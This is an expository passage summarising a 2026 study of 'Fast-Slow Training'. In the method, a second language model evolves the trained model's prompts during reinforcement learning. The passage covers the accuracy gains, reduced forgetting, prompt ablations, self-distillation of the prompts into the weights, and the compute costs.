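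If a good prompt reduces how much the weights have to change, developers could choose to keep some lessons in the prompt permanently. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called Fast-Slow Training. After every six steps of reinforcement learning, a second language model reads some of the trained model's recent attempts and proposes small edits to the trained model's prompt. The method keeps up to eight prompts that do well on different problems, and reinforcement learning continues with those prompts.

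The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen3-8B. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the accuracy it was approaching:

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With evolving prompts | Reduction in steps needed to match ordinary training's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% | 3.0 times |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% | 1.4 times |
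| Finding evidence for factual claims | 17.3% | 25.0% | 3.0 times |

The weights also moved as much as 70% less from the original model at the same level of reward, which seems to have left the model better able to learn new tasks. When a model trained on mathematics in the ordinary way was then trained on factual claims, its accuracy on the claims fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model trained on mathematics with evolving prompts learned the factual task about as well as the original model did.

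Removing the prompts shows how much of the skill was not in the weights. On program outputs, accuracy fell from 43.1% to 25.1%, well below the 38.1% of a model trained without them. On factual claims, it fell from 21.2% to 11.6%, compared with 16.4% for ordinary training. In mathematics, almost all the improvement was in the weights, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to the starting model being poor at following instructions.

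Another experiment bears on whether early reliance on a prompt can speed up learning in the weights, a question Ku and colleagues left open. The model had to find a path between two points in a network, which it almost never managed before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no visible progress for about 250 steps. With evolving prompts, the reward began to rise at around step 50, after the model had used the first few prompts to solve a small number of problems, giving reinforcement learning some successes to learn from. This resembles the first phase of the Baldwin effect, in which learning gives selection something to act on. But the model had its prompts throughout, so the faster rise in reward doesn't show how well the trained weights would perform without them.

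Tiwari and colleagues also tried to move the prompts into the weights by *on-policy self-distillation*, in which a model with extra context teaches itself to do without it. The model answers a question x without the evolved prompt φ. A fixed copy of the model reads the same answer with the prompt, and training reduces

L = E[Σ KL(π_θ(·|x, y_<t), π_θ̄(·|x, φ, y_<t))],

where the sum runs over every token of the answer and y_<t is the text written so far. The first distribution is the student's prediction of the next token without the prompt, and the second is the teacher's prediction with it. Because the student writes the answers, it receives guidance on the mistakes it actually makes.

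Repeated rounds of this raised the model's accuracy on the task with factual claims above what it had reached with the prompts alone. Accuracy still leveled off well below that of Fast-Slow Training, which also trains the weights directly on the reward.

Keeping lessons in the prompt requires testing candidate prompts, which increased the number of attempts per training step by 18% to 48% and, on program outputs, doubled the time per step from 163 to 329 seconds. But the method needed fewer steps, so it reached ordinary training's best accuracy with 16% to 51% fewer attempts in total. On factual claims, reusing the prompt tests as training data cut the time per step by about 30%.

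The weights and prompts also become dependent on each other. Replacing the evolved prompt with one optimized for the original model lowered accuracy on factual claims from 21.2% to 17.9%. The prompts get longer, too. The instructions for predicting program outputs grew from four sentences to several hundred words, mostly warnings about particular mistakes, and the model has to process all of them on every use.
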